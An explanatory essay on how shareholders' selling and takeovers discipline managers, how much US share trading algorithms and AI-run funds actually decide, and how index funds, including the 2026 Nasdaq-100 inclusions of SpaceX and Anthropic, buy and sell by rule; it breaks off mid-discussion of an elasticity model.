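# Algorithmic trading, AI-run funds and the human decision to sell a company's shares

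## How selling shares and takeovers restrain a company's managers

In a listed company, one whose shares anyone can buy on a stock exchange, the owners and the managers are mostly different people. A large company may have hundreds of thousands of owners, few of whom know much about its daily affairs, but they can still restrain its managers by voting, complaining or selling. Selling lowers the share price, which costs the managers money and may attract a bidder who buys the whole company and replaces them. Economists and lawyers worked out most of this theory between the 1960s and the 2000s, largely with human sellers in mind. Computer programs now place many of the orders in stock markets, and AI systems have begun to choose some of the shares. How much these owners can still restrain managers depends on which parts of the process need a person.

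### Shares and their prices

A share is a small piece of a company. It entitles its holder to a matching part of any profits the company pays out, and usually to one vote in electing the board of directors, which hires and dismisses the chief executive.

Buyers and sellers set a company's share price by sending orders to an exchange, where a trade takes place when one person's offer to buy meets another's offer to sell. The price in the news is that of the latest trade. Much of the trading passes through market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell all day and earn a small margin for it. A run of sell orders makes a market maker suspect that somebody has bad news, so it lowers the price at which it will buy. In this way, trading moves the price towards what traders know about the company, a process economists call price discovery. Price informativeness is how well the price predicts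 the company's later profits or value. A price may react to a headline within a fraction of a second and still be a poor guide to profits three years later.

Managers have several reasons to care about their company's share price. Many are paid partly in shares, so a chief executive with a million shares loses $1 million each time the price drops by a dollar. The price also affects what it costs the company to raise money. Suppose a company with 20 million shares needs $100 million for a factory. At $50 a share it must issue 2 million new shares, and the existing owners keep about 91% of the company. At $40 it must issue 2.5 million, and they keep about 89%. A low price also makes the company cheaper to buy for a bidder who wants to run it differently.

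### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the owners' two responses their usual names in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). For shareholders, exit here means selling shares, or declining to buy them, because of how the managers run the company or how well the investor expects it to do. Voice means trying to change the company while staying an owner, by voting or talking to its managers. A family that sells shares to pay for a house has not exited in this sense, although a buyer cannot tell the difference from the order.

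Hirschman came to the idea through the Nigerian railways, as Justin Fox recounts in The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*. The railways performed badly even though trucks competed with them. The customers with most reason to complain, businesses with cargo to ship, had switched to trucks, and the managers hardly minded the lost revenue because the state covered it. Hirschman saw a similar danger in the stock market, where the best-informed shareholders follow the "Wall Street rule" and sell when they dislike the management, which might leave bad managers unchallenged. Fox notes that one answer since then has been to tie managers' pay more closely to the share price, so that they lose money when shareholders' selling lowers it.

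### The threat of exit

Two papers turned that answer into a theory. Admati and Pfleiderer (2009), in *The "Wall Street Walk" and Shareholder Activism*, asked whether a large shareholder who knows more than the market can discipline managers just by being ready to sell. Edmans (2009), in *Blockholder Trading, Market Efficiency, and Managerial Myopia*, asked a related question about managers who neglect the long term. Both papers are about blockholders, investors who own a large stake in a company, often 5% or more, but not enough to control it.

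A simplified version of the argument fits on one line. The manager behaves if

w × dP > b

where w is the number of shares the manager holds, dP is the fall in the price when an informed owner sells, and b is the manager's private gain from misbehaving: an acquisition that brings prestige and a bigger salary, say, but loses the owners money. Take a manager with 1 million shares, a price fall of $6 and a private gain of $4 million. Misbehaving costs $6 million and brings in $4 million, so the manager leaves the acquisition alone, the owner has no reason to sell, and an outsider sees nothing happen at all. The threat does the work.

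The threat is fragile, however. If the owner notices misbehaviour with probability q, the manager weighs q × $6 million against $4 million, so the threat fails once q drops below two-thirds. It fails completely if the sale carries no information. Suppose everyone knows that a pension fund sells the same number of shares every January to pay its pensioners. Other traders learn nothing about the company from the sale. The price may dip for an hour while buyers come forward, but the company's prospects have not changed, so dP is close to zero and the manager takes the $4 million.

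The model in Edmans goes further, because gathering information takes effort and somebody must have a reason to make it. Suppose a company reports weak earnings, and outsiders think it equally likely to be a bad company or a good one that has spent heavily on something that will pay off later. If its shares will turn out to be worth $100 in the good case and nothing in the bad one, they trade at $50. A blockholder can investigate with an effort μ between 0 and 1, and greater effort costs her more. Her conclusion is correct with probability ½ + ½μ. At μ = 0.6 she is right 80% of the time, so on her evidence the shares are worth $80 if she finds a good company and $20 if she finds a bad one, in which case she sells.

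Other traders see only the total of all orders, which mixes hers with those of people trading for other reasons, so on average she sells for more than $20. The difference is her reward for the research. Her selling still pulls the price below $50 on average, and her holding raises it above $50. At μ = 0 both of her estimates are $50, so her sale carries no information, like the pension fund's in January.

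Large shareholders have more reason than small ones to look for bad news about a company, because most mutual funds, pension funds and insurers cannot sell short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. They can benefit from bad news only by selling shares they already own, so the more they own, the more a discovery is worth. Past a certain size the advantage reverses, because a very large block leaves few shares in other hands and the owner can no longer sell the whole stake in such a thin market. A medium-sized block is therefore best, and American ownership roughly fits that pattern. In figures that Edmans cites, 96% of US firms had a shareholder with at least 5%, while only 20% of large ones had a shareholder with at least 20%.

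Edmans is concerned with short-termism, which is common. In a survey he cites, 78% of executives said they would sacrifice long-term value to meet an earnings target. Paying managers in shares can make this worse if the share price follows the latest earnings. An informed blockholder who keeps her shares through a bad quarter shows other traders that the weak earnings probably have a good explanation, but only if she could easily have found a buyer.

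Both papers' results have limits. Admati and Pfleiderer found that giving the large shareholder more private information need not strengthen the threat of exit, and that the threat's effect can differ greatly between stopping managers from doing something harmful and getting them to do something useful. A more awkward problem is that most blockholders manage other people's money. *The Wall Street Walk when Blockholders Compete for Flows* (Dasgupta and Piacentino, 2015) uses a model to show that the threat of exit loses credibility when fund managers compete for clients' capital. A fund manager might hesitate to sell a large holding at a loss because clients can see the sale as an admission of having chosen badly. In the model, managers with more of their own money in the fund use exit more effectively. The threat therefore depends on the seller's goals as well as on what the seller knows.

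### Does the threat change anything?

When the threat of selling restrains managers, owners don't need to sell, so counting sales can't measure the threat's effect. In *Exit as Governance*, Bharath, Jayaraman and Nagar (2013) instead studied liquidity, the ease with which an owner can sell a large number of shares without moving the price much. If the threat of exit restrains managers, an event that makes shares harder to sell should do the most damage to companies that have shareholders with large stakes, because those companies lose the most discipline.

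They first studied two foreign shocks, the Asian financial crisis and the Russian default of the late 1990s, which made US shares less liquid for reasons that had little to do with any single US company. They measured value with Q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets. During the crises, block ownership higher by one standard deviation (a statistical measure of how widely companies differ) went with a fall of about 4.1% in Q. They then studied the opposite kind of shock, in early 2001, when US exchanges made trading easier by starting to quote prices in cents instead of sixteenths of a dollar. The same difference in block ownership then went with a rise of about 7.1% in Q. To check for trends already under way, they repeated the exercise on the periods just before each event and found no comparable effect.

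Liquidity might also help owners who prefer voice, since it lets them buy more shares cheaply before they press for change. But the effect was far stronger where managers' own wealth moved with the share price (w in the formula). This is the most telling result, because that link has no direct role in theories of voice. The effect also held among companies whose managers were well protected against intervention. However, Q measures what investors would pay for a company, not what its managers did, so the change in behaviour is an inference. The researchers were wary of the fall of about 2.5% they found in the 2008 financial crisis, because that crisis hurt American companies in many other ways.

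In a later study, *Exit or Voice?*, Saint-Jean (2025) looked at conduct more directly, sorting US mutual funds by their holdings and votes to see which ones moved companies towards socially responsible behaviour. Voice generally worked, particularly when directors were up for re-election. Exit worked mainly in firms where the chief executive's wealth depended heavily on performance. The earlier study points to the same condition, though it used a different method and measured a different outcome.

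An old objection is that when shares are easy to sell, an owner who could fix a company by staying and fighting may find it simpler to leave, and the next owner may do the same. Back, Li and Ljungqvist (2013), in *Liquidity and Governance*, modelled a large investor who alone knows whether she plans to intervene, and found that greater liquidity makes her more likely to sell her block instead. They then tested this with three separate sources of outside variation in liquidity and four measures of blockholder activism, and found that greater liquidity harmed governance on average.

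This is hard to reconcile with the 7.1%, but perhaps less so than it seems. Back and colleagues measured activism, which is voice, while Bharath and colleagues measured company value, which can rise even as voice declines if exit replaces it. Bharath and colleagues also cite work by Edmans, Fang and Zur that fits this reading. In that work, liquidity encouraged investors to build blocks, and then made them more likely to choose exit over voice. The net effect is still disputed. But if liquid markets do push owners from voice towards exit, what other traders learn from their sales matters a good deal more.

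### The market for corporate control

If shareholders' selling keeps a company's share price low for long enough, it can also attract a takeover. The American lawyer Henry Manne explained why in his 1965 article *Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control*, at a time when economists thought about mergers almost entirely in terms of monopoly and economies of scale. Manne argued that control of a company is a valuable asset and that people compete to buy it. His argument assumes "a high positive correlation" between how efficiently managers run a company and its share price, as McChesney (1999) points out in *Manne, Mergers, and the Market for Corporate Control*. If bad management lowers the price, then the worse the managers, the more someone can profit by buying the company, replacing them and running it properly. This protects small shareholders even if they don't monitor the managers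 themselves. Manne argued that the new managers would have a reason to look for improvements, but he did not say what those improvements would be.

The bidder can bypass the managers with a tender offer, a public offer to buy shares directly from the shareholders at a stated price. Such offers appeared in Britain in the mid-1950s and in the United States some years later, according to *Takeovers*, a survey of the research by Burkart and Panunzi (2008). In the 1980s almost a quarter of large US corporations received a hostile bid, one that the target's board opposed. But hostile bids were never more than 30% of American takeovers, and they became much less common in the 1990s. As with selling shares, the threat of a hostile bid may restrain managers more than actual bids do.

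Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation*, found a flaw in the argument. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 each under its present managers and would be worth $130 under a bidder, who offers every shareholder $120 a share on condition that a majority accept. Both sides would gain if the bid succeeded, but a small shareholder's few shares will not decide whether it does.

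| | The bid succeeds | The bid fails |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts the offer | $120 | $100 |
| She refuses the offer | $130 | $100 |

A shareholder who refuses the bid is never worse off, and is $10 better off if it succeeds. Every other small shareholder can make the same calculation, so they all refuse, the bid fails, and the shares stay at $100 under the old managers. To succeed, the bidder would have to offer the full $130, which leaves no profit to cover even the lawyers' fees. By free-riding on the bidder's work, the shareholders ensure that nobody does it. A badly run company with many small owners may therefore be quite safe from a takeover, the opposite of what one would expect from Manne's account.

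Takeovers do happen, so there must be ways around this problem. Grossman and Hart proposed that a company's charter should let a successful bidder withhold part of the gain from shareholders who refused to sell. If the bidder could take $15 a share out of the company after winning, a shareholder who held out would be left with $115 a share and would do better to accept $120. Many legal systems get a similar result by letting a bidder who has won a large enough majority force the remaining shareholders to sell. A bidder can also quietly buy a stake beforehand at $100 a share and gain $30 on each of those shares, even if it pays the full $130 for the others.

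Large shareholders change the calculation as well, because their decisions can determine the outcome. Holmstrom and Nalebuff (1992), in *To The Raider Goes The Surplus?*, showed that a bidder may capture a significant part of the gain when shareholdings are large and unequal. *Takeover Bids below the Expected Value of Minority Shares* relaxes the assumption that everyone can predict the result, and an offer of $120 then has some chance of success. The problem therefore hinders takeovers without preventing them, and the outcome depends on who holds the shares and how each of them decides.

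Voice has the same weakness. As *Activism and Takeovers* points out, shareholders who stay passive also share in whatever an activist achieves. If better management would add $30 million to a company's value, an owner with 1% who campaigns for it gets only $300,000 of that but pays for the whole campaign.

Some of the research that Burkart and Panunzi review found that hostile bidders go after poorly performing firms, but other studies found no significant difference between targets and other firms. Small size was the more reliable predictor. Whether a low share price itself prompts a bid is a separate and difficult question. The evidence on who gains from takeovers is clearer. Target shareholders typically receive 15 to 30% more than they could otherwise have expected, while buyer and target together gain only 1 to 3%. Nearly all of the benefit goes to the selling shareholders, much as one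 would expect if they can hold out for a higher price.

### Four layers of delegation

The condition w × dP > b can hold whether the seller is a person or a program, as long as other traders learn something about the company from the sale. A program that had correctly spotted a reckless acquisition would deter a manager as much as a person would, but random selling would deter no one, even if a person did it. Somebody still has to decide what counts as running a company well, over how many years to judge it, and what to do if the company falls short. An owner, or a fund acting for one, can hand more or less of this work to a machine. The work can be separated into four layers.

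*Execution* is the placing of orders. A fund manager decides to sell 2 million shares of a retailer, and a program splits the order into thousands of small pieces and spreads them over three days to avoid pushing the price down. The manager still makes the judgment about the retailer, but the program may hide that judgment from other traders for a while, which affects how quickly the price falls.

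*Information* means finding and reading evidence. For example, an AI system might go through the accounts and local press for thousands of companies and report that one of them keeps changing its auditors. An analyst then reads the report and decides what to do, but chooses only among the things the system brought up.

*Decision* is the choice of what to sell. For example, a fund's model might score every company in the portfolio each night and sell the lowest fifty in the morning, without anyone looking at the names. The sales may well reflect how those companies are doing, but no one has formed a view of any of them, and the fund's staff may be unable to explain why a particular company was sold.

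The *mandate* is the goal and limits that owners set for the person or system that manages their money. A saver who tells an AI system to aim for steady growth over twenty years and avoid tobacco companies has kept the mandate and delegated the other three layers. If the saver instead asks the system what the goal should be and accepts its answer, the saver has delegated the mandate too.

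## How much of US share trading is done by algorithms

Most published estimates of automated trading measure it as a percentage of volume, the number or value of shares traded. They are useful for describing how traders place orders, but much less useful for finding out who decided to sell.

In 2025 traders in the United States exchanged an average of 17.6 billion shares a day, worth about $1.1 trillion, according to the *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026) from Cboe, a company that runs several exchanges. That was 44.6% more than in 2024. The busiest day was 9 April, when President Trump paused most of his new tariffs and almost 31 billion shares changed hands.

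Off-exchange trading made up 50.6% of the year's volume, the first year it exceeded half. Private trading venues handled about a fifth of this off-exchange volume, and dealers handled the rest by trading with customers directly. Many of those customers were private investors, whose brokers often pass their orders to a wholesaler, a large market maker that fills them itself. MEMX's *Year in Review* (2026) puts the wholesalers' market share at 32%. Citadel Securities, one of the wholesalers, puts its own share of US private investors' trading at about 35% in its *Global Market Intelligence 1H 2026 Market Structure & Flows* (2026).

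Volume has stayed high in 2026. It averaged 20.0 billion shares a day in February (SIFMA, 2026, *Monthly Equities and Options Market Metrics and Trends*) and 17.4 billion in July, when 50.1% traded off-exchange (Cboe, 2026, *Market Metrics That Matter*). On 19 November NYSE (2026), the group that runs the New York Stock Exchange, announced record trading volume. *U.S. Exchanges Handle Record Volumes* (Basar, 2026) reported that the NYSE had processed more than a trillion messages in one day, for the third time in its history. These messages are mostly instructions to place, change or cancel orders. Over a regular session of six and a half hours, a trillion messages is about 43 million a second, so programs must be sending nearly all of them.

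SIFMA, a trade association for brokers and banks, found that 28.7% of the shares traded in February were in exchange-traded funds rather than individual companies. These funds hold baskets of shares or other assets, and someone who sells shares in one usually hasn't formed a view on any particular company in it.

### Where the claim of 60 to 75% came from

Articles often state that algorithms account for 60 to 75% of US share trading. Volume reports can't confirm this, because they sort trades by where they took place, not by whether a program placed the order. The claim appears to come from two 2009 estimates of something narrower than algorithmic trading as a whole.

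In February 2009, Lee estimated in *New World Order*, a report for the consultancy Aite Group, that high-frequency trading firms were responsible for more than 60% of average daily volume. These firms trade with their own money, using very fast computers, and may hold a share for only seconds. In July, Robert Iati of a rival consultancy, TABB Group, put the figure at 73%, which news media around the world repeated. Two months later TABB cut its estimate to 70% (Mondo Visione, *New TABB Group Research On US Equity High-Frequency Trading*, 2009). TABB admitted that the exact share was debatable because definitions were unclear and evidence was lacking.

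It is also unclear what the 70% is a share of. TABB said it estimated the proportion of volume and trades that "involve" high-frequency strategies, and every trade has both a buyer and a seller. If a high-frequency firm is on at least one side of 70% of trades, these firms could do anywhere from 35% of all buying and selling, if they never trade with each other, to 70%, if they trade only with each other.

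People soon confused high-frequency trading with algorithmic trading. Skinner (2010), a finance blogger, complained that Wikipedia had credited the 73% to Aite, and pointed out that algorithmic trading covers any programmed trading, including by investors who then hold the shares for years. At about the same time, WatersTechnology's *Predatory Algorithms On the Prowl* put automated trading at "between 60 and 75 percent" of the New York Stock Exchange's volume, without naming a source. More recently, Cocksedge, in *Beyond the Data*, gave 60 to 73% for algorithmic trading and attributed it to JP Morgan, Bloomberg and a 2022 survey by the Bank for International Settlements, though that survey covers currencies and derivatives, not shares.

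By July 2026 the number had reached 80%, which 陆 (2026), in *硅谷观察｜华尔街的隐秘革命* (roughly, "Wall Street's hidden revolution"), attributed to talk among New York hedge funds. In early June the chipmaker Broadcom had forecast $16 billion in quarterly AI chip sales, below the $17.2 billion Wall Street expected, and its shares fell 14%. The article concluded from the 80% figure that algorithms, not analysts or fund managers, made the decision to sell. That might be true, but a figure for trading volume can't establish it. A disappointing forecast would also give human owners a reason to sell.

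Exchanges in other countries have produced firmer numbers. The London Stock Exchange calculated that 33% of trades on its order book in the first quarter of 2010 were high-frequency, or 32% by value, well below the American estimates of the time. Data from India's National Stock Exchange cover all algorithmic trading, which accounted for about 54% of share trading by value by the end of February 2025, according to Business Standard's *Trading with machine*. People had done most share trading there until the 2023–24 financial year, although algorithms had led in Indian derivatives for most of a decade. These markets differ from the American one, so neither country's figures can be used as an estimate for the US.

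In *How U.S Liquidity is Being Redefined*, written for the broker Liquidnet, O'Connor (2025) put high-frequency firms and non-bank market makers at close to 45% of US volume. This is the best available current figure for the fastest traders. Their share has not necessarily fallen from TABB's figure of 70% for 2009, because TABB may have counted all trades with such a firm on at least one side. If it did, the two figures could describe much the same market.

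### What the algorithms do

An execution algorithm carries out a decision that somebody has already made. The most popular kind aims for the volume-weighted average price, or VWAP:

VWAP = (price × number of shares, added up over all trades) ÷ total number of shares traded

If 300 shares trade at $50 and 100 at $52, the VWAP is $50.50. A fund that sells at about this price has done no worse than the market as a whole that day. To get close to it, the program spreads its orders to match the usual pattern of trading. If a tenth of a day's trading normally happens in the last half hour, the program keeps a tenth of the fund's shares until then.

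The TRADE's *The 2026 Algorithmic Trading Survey* (2026) found that 82% of the traditional fund managers who responded used volume-weighted average price (VWAP) algorithms, 76% used programs that look for buyers on venues where orders stay hidden until they trade, and 70% used programs that keep their sales to a fixed proportion of market volume. About a third of respondents put at least 80% of their trading by value through algorithms, up from about a quarter a year earlier. But respondents were rating the companies that supply their algorithms, so the survey reaches few people who don't use them, and 78% of respondents were in Britain or the rest of Europe. Markets Media's *US Equities Trading Revenues Jumped in 2025* (2026) reports a lower estimate from the research firm Crisil Coalition Greenwich, which found that algorithms and smart order routers, programs that choose a venue for each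 order, handled 43% of trading by investment firms in the 2025 financial year.

Market-making programs do the job of the dealers who once stood on the exchange floor. Sussman (2009), TABB's director of research, told a US Senate committee that "little has changed in providing liquidity except speed". When he entered the industry in 1998, a private investor's order took minutes to complete, and by 2009 it took milliseconds. A market-making program itself determines when to buy and sell, based on incoming orders and the shares it already holds. A chief executive's five-year plan is irrelevant to these trades when the program is likely to sell the shares within hours.

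High-frequency arbitrage programs look for the same thing selling at two prices. TABB Group (2012) described computers that analyse millions of quotes a second, buy whatever looks underpriced and sell whatever looks overpriced. If an exchange-traded fund trades at $99.90 while the shares behind each unit are worth $100, a program can buy the fund and sell all of those shares at once. It sells shares in well-run and badly run companies alike, because the trade is based only on the ten-cent gap.

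Quantitative funds use programs to choose what to own. A program might buy shares in companies whose profits have risen faster than their share prices, and sell those where the reverse has happened. Some of these funds trade very quickly, while others hold shares for months. These are the funds that have handed over the decision that matters for exit, which is the choice between companies. But many of their models use only price patterns, so a sale may have little to do with how the company is run.

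### One sale, counted several ways

Suppose a fund manager decides that a retailer's chief executive is wasting shareholders' money, and sells the fund's 1,000,000 shares. An execution program splits the sale into 5,000 orders of 200 shares each. Orders this small are common. O'Connor notes that by 2023 the average trade on American private venues was below 100 shares. Market-making programs buy all the shares and soon sell them to a pension fund, whose manager thinks the retailer will recover and is using another execution program to buy.

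The total volume is 2,000,000 shares, and a program placed every order. A market maker took part in every trade and did half of all the buying and selling. If the shares had passed through two market makers, the volume would have been 3,000,000 and market makers would have done two-thirds of the buying and selling. In both cases, two people formed a view of the retailer, and one decided to sell while the other decided to buy. The first manager's view can still affect the price through the market makers' bids.

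If the first manager were replaced by a model that scores every retailer overnight and sells shares in the worst ones, none of the volume figures would change, even though a machine would have made the decision to sell.

Volume also gives the most weight to the most frequent traders. A large shareholder who sells once in five years accounts for very little of it, even if that sale leads to the chief executive's removal.

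### How European law defines algorithmic trading

MiFID II, the European Union's main law on financial markets, has applied since January 2018. It defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm, with limited or no human intervention, automatically sets individual parameters of an order, such as whether to start it, its timing, price or quantity, or how to manage it afterwards. The algorithm needs to set only one of these. The fund manager's sale of the retailer's shares therefore counts, because a program chose the timing and size of each piece.

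The EU definition excludes systems that only route orders to trading venues, process orders without setting any of their parameters, confirm orders, or handle the paperwork after a trade. Crisil Coalition Greenwich included order routers in its 43% figure, so that figure probably covers some trading that the EU would leave out.

The law treats high-frequency trading as a narrower category. A firm falls into it if it has equipment designed to minimise delays, a system that starts orders without a person approving each one, and a high rate of messages. The detailed rules set the threshold at an average of two messages a second in any one share or other instrument, or four a second across all instruments on a venue.

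On a plain reading, the definition also leaves out some decisions that machines make. Suppose a model picks fifty stocks to sell, and a trader at the fund then phones a broker to agree a price, time and quantity for each one. This isn't algorithmic trading under the definition, because a person set the terms of every order. That is reasonable in a law concerned largely with malfunctioning programs, but it makes the legal category a poor guide to whether a person or a machine decided to sell.

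When an investment firm in the EU decides to make a trade, its confidential report to regulators must identify the person or algorithm responsible for the decision and, separately, the person or algorithm responsible for executing the trade. Totals from those two fields would show how often algorithms in Europe decide on trades as well as execute them.

### How much trading does a machine decide?

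The US total depends mostly on how much trading quantitative funds do, and the data on that are poor. The usual figure is 27%. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, took it from a 2017 *Wall Street Journal* article, whose source was TABB. They describe it as a share of "all equity trading of any investor", which may or may not include trading by market makers. If it doesn't, and market makers and high-frequency firms do 45% of all trading, then the quantitative funds' share is 27% of the remaining 55%, or about 15% of all trading.

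A newer, second-hand figure supports the same conclusion. *What Does the Stock–Crypto Investor Divide Signal for the Future?* (Bashir, 2025) reports data shared by a market newsletter, the Kobeissi Letter, showing that funds of all kinds, including quantitative ones, did 31% of US trading in the third quarter of 2025. That is close to the 30.2% for institutions in 2025 that CryptoRank quotes from Bloomberg, and it makes it unlikely that quantitative funds alone did 27% of all trading.

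Bashir's breakdown of the 31% is confusing. It gives traditional mutual funds and traditional hedge funds about 15% each, which would leave quantitative funds with 1%. If the two groups had 15% between them, quantitative funds would have about 16%. This reading seems more likely, since the first would mean that quantitative trading had almost disappeared. It also agrees with the 15% from the older figure, but both estimates remain weak.

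The table puts the pieces together. The 21% for private investors is a Bloomberg Intelligence figure that SIFMA cites.

| Who trades | Rough share of US buying and selling, 2025 | What programs usually decide |
|---|---|---|
| Market makers and high-frequency firms | 45% | Whether, when and at what price to trade |
| Private investors | 21% | Little, since a person usually picks the share |
| Quantitative funds | 15% (possibly 1 to 16%) | Which shares to buy and sell |
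| Other funds | 15% (possibly up to 30%) | How to carry out an order |

The estimates come from different sources but add up to 96%, so they are at least compatible. They suggest that a program sets some part of the order for at least 58% of buying and selling, which is the 45% plus 43% of the funds' 31%. If programs handle all of the funds' orders, the share is 76%. The old claim of 60 to 75% may therefore be about right for algorithmic trading today, even though it was based on estimates of something else.

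Programs decide whether to trade in about 60% of US share trading, but three-quarters of that is market making and other high-frequency trading. Programs that choose between companies probably account for about 15% of all trading, and possibly as little as 1%. The part that responds to how companies are doing must be smaller still, because some of these programs follow only prices. People choose the shares in most of the remaining 36% or so, except in trades by index funds, which follow a published list.

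## Index funds, which buy and sell by rule

An index fund owns the shares on a published list, such as the S&P 500 or the Nasdaq-100, in proportions set by the list's publisher, the index provider. The provider usually weights companies by market value (share price times number of shares). Unlike high-frequency firms, index funds own a large part of the market and seldom trade. They also keep holding companies that are widely considered badly run.

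### When an index fund trades

If a fund owns 1% of every company in its index, and one of these companies has 1 billion shares at $100 each, the fund holds 10 million of them, worth $1 billion. If a newspaper then reveals that the chief executive has been hiding losses, and the price drops to $60, the fund's stake falls to $600 million. The company's value in the index also falls by 40%, so the fund still holds what the index requires and doesn't trade.

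An index fund does trade when savers put money in or take it out. If a company makes up 2% of the index, a saver who withdraws $10,000 makes the fund sell $200 of that company's shares and $9,800 of other companies' shares. Even if she is leaving because the company's chief executive appalled her, nearly all of the shares sold are in other companies.

The fund also trades when a company issues or buys back shares. If the company buys back 50 million of its 1 billion shares, the fund must sell 500,000 to keep owning 1%. If the managers issue 50 million new shares to pay for a foolish acquisition, the fund must buy 500,000, even though an owner who disliked the acquisition would sell.

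Finally, the fund trades when the provider adds or drops a company. Under its rules for the Nasdaq-100, Nasdaq (2026) ranks companies by market value every quarter. In March, June and September it removes any that have fallen out of the top 125. In June 2026 it added five companies, including the AI cloud firm CoreWeave, and removed five others, including the cable company Charter Communications. A company can also lose its place by going bankrupt, merging, moving to another exchange or becoming a financial firm. None of the listed grounds for removal concerns the quality of a company's management.

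Bad management can still lead index funds to sell indirectly. If other investors sell, the company's market value may fall far enough that the company drops out of the top 125, and then the index funds sell too. By that time the price already reflects the other investors' opinion, and anyone can look up the ranking. Investors therefore learn no more from the funds' sale than from a sale by the pension fund that sells every January. A chief executive whose largest shareholder is an index fund thus has little reason to fear that the fund will sell.

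### How much of the market is passive

Passive investors follow an index, either through a fund or on their own. Estimates of their share of the US stock market in 2020 differ by more than a factor of two. The Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade body, put it at 15%, counting only index mutual funds and exchange-traded funds. An early version of a study by Chinco and Sammon put it at at least 37.8%, as Eckett reports in *Passive ownership double size of previous estimations, research finds*.

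The difference comes from investors who don't appear in the fund figures. A large pension fund can buy the shares in the S&P 500 directly, in the right proportions, without paying anyone for an index fund. Chinco and Sammon (2024), in *The passive ownership share is double what you think it is*, found these hidden indexers by looking at the trading they cause. When an index changes, everyone who follows it has to trade, and most do so at the end of that day. Loualiche (2023), discussing *The Passive-Ownership Share Is Double What You Think It Is*, reduced the method to one line:

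money following the index × the company's weight = shares traded × price

Suppose a company enters an index with a weight of 0.2%, and $10 billion more of its shares than normal trade at the close. Investors tracking the index would then have $10 billion ÷ 0.002, or $5 trillion, invested in it. If published index funds account for only $2 trillion, other investors must be tracking the index with the remaining $3 trillion. This estimate could be too high if hedge funds trade heavily with each other that day, and too low if some indexers trade earlier or later.

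Actively managed funds' share of US fund assets fell from 81% in 2010 to 52% in 2023, according to *A comprehensive review and analysis of different modeling approaches* (2026). Nearly half of the money in funds is therefore probably passive, but funds own only part of the stock market, so this figure, which often appears beside the other two, measures something different. The 37.8% is the best guide to how many shares are held by owners who won't sell over bad management. It is six years old, and the share is probably higher now because passive funds kept growing after 2020.

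### How SpaceX entered the Nasdaq-100

Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, began trading on Nasdaq on 12 June 2026 after raising $75 billion in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Funds that follow the Nasdaq-100 had to buy its shares less than four weeks later, because Nasdaq had just changed its rules.

Until May 2026, a company could normally join the Nasdaq-100 only at the annual review in December or when another company left, and only after three months of trading. At least 10% of its shares also had to be in free float (available for the public to trade). In February, Nasdaq proposed changing these rules and asked for comments. Fund managers were mostly in favour. Several individual investors objected, in nearly identical letters, that funds might buy unproven or overpriced shares. On 30 March, Nasdaq announced that its index division, Nasdaq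 Global Indexes, had approved the new rules. Opponents also took the matter to the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Letter Type C*, a form letter on the SEC's website, asks the regulator to consider delaying or narrowing the change.

Under the new "fast entry" rule, a newly listed company joins the index after 15 trading days if its market value would put it among the 40 largest members. Nasdaq ranks the company on the seventh day and announces the result on the tenth. Nasdaq announced on 26 June, SpaceX's tenth trading day, that the company would join on 7 July.

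Nasdaq also dropped the 10% minimum and limited the weight of companies with little free float:

value counted = the smaller of (value of all listed shares) and (3 × value of the free float)

Nasdaq originally proposed a multiple of five but cut it to three after the consultation. In Nasdaq's example, a company worth $1 trillion has 6% of its shares in free float, worth $60 billion. The index counts the company as worth three times that, $180 billion, which would have given it a weight of about 1% in March. If funds with $600 billion follow the index, they must buy $6 billion of the company's shares, a tenth of those available.

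Analysts at JPMorgan estimated that index funds would have to buy about $4.3 billion of SpaceX shares, according to International Business Times' *How Hedge Funds Made Billions From Forced Buying of SpaceX Shares* (2026). That is about half a percent of the more than $800 billion that follows the Nasdaq-100. Hedge funds bought first, often with borrowed money, and then sold to the index funds. Such trades were already common. In the second quarter, before SpaceX joined the Nasdaq-100, trading connected with index changes of all kinds reached a record of about $1.3 trillion, roughly twice the quarterly average of the previous year.

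SpaceX shares rose 50% by their third day of trading, then fell about 15% over their first six days in the index, according to *Hedge Funds Are Positioning for an Estimated $19 Billion Index-Inclusion Trade* (2026). Other news may have contributed to both moves. But a hedge fund that sold on 6 July because index funds were there to buy was not judging how Musk runs the company.

Other index providers made different choices about SpaceX. Asianet Newsable (2026) reports that FTSE Russell changed its rules in May to admit very large new companies after five trading days. FTSE Russell then added SpaceX to its main US indexes in late June. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) considered similar exceptions for the S&P 500 and rejected them on 4 June. To join the index, a new company must still have traded for twelve months, have at least 10% of its shares in free float, and have made a profit both in its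 latest quarter and over its latest four quarters combined. Because of that decision, a saver with an S&P 500 fund did not come to own SpaceX shares in July, unlike a saver with a Nasdaq-100 fund.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Bloomberg report that Anthropic, the AI company, will join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, and that JPMorgan expects index funds to buy more than $12 billion of its shares. If Anthropic lists on 19 November, the planned date given in Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026), its fifteenth trading day would be 10 December. That is in the same month as the annual review, so under the index's rules Anthropic has to wait for the review to take effect.

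### Whether other investors fill the gap

The fund company Vanguard advises savers to "let markets, not hype, settle the outcomes" (*Anthropic's IPO puts index rules in the spotlight*, 2026). Index funds leave other investors to do this. Many economists think this does little harm, because a few well-informed investors with enough money can correct a wrong price for everybody. If some investors stop looking for mispriced shares, looking becomes more profitable for the rest, who will look harder. A standard model of markets by Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) works like this, and later research has shown that in its basic version a rise in passive investing leaves prices as informative as before.

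Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche (2025), in *How Competitive Is the Stock Market?*, measured how far this happens. They used elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which an investor increases a holding when the price falls by 1%. An index fund's elasticity is zero, because it doesn't buy more when a share gets cheaper. In their model, an active investor's elasticity depends partly on everyone else's:

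E = E₀ − χ × M

Here E₀ is the investor's own tendency to react to prices, M is the average elasticity of the whole market, and χ (chi) measures how strongly investors respond to each other. If χ were zero, nobody would replace the investors who became passive, whereas if it were extremely large, the others would replace them completely.

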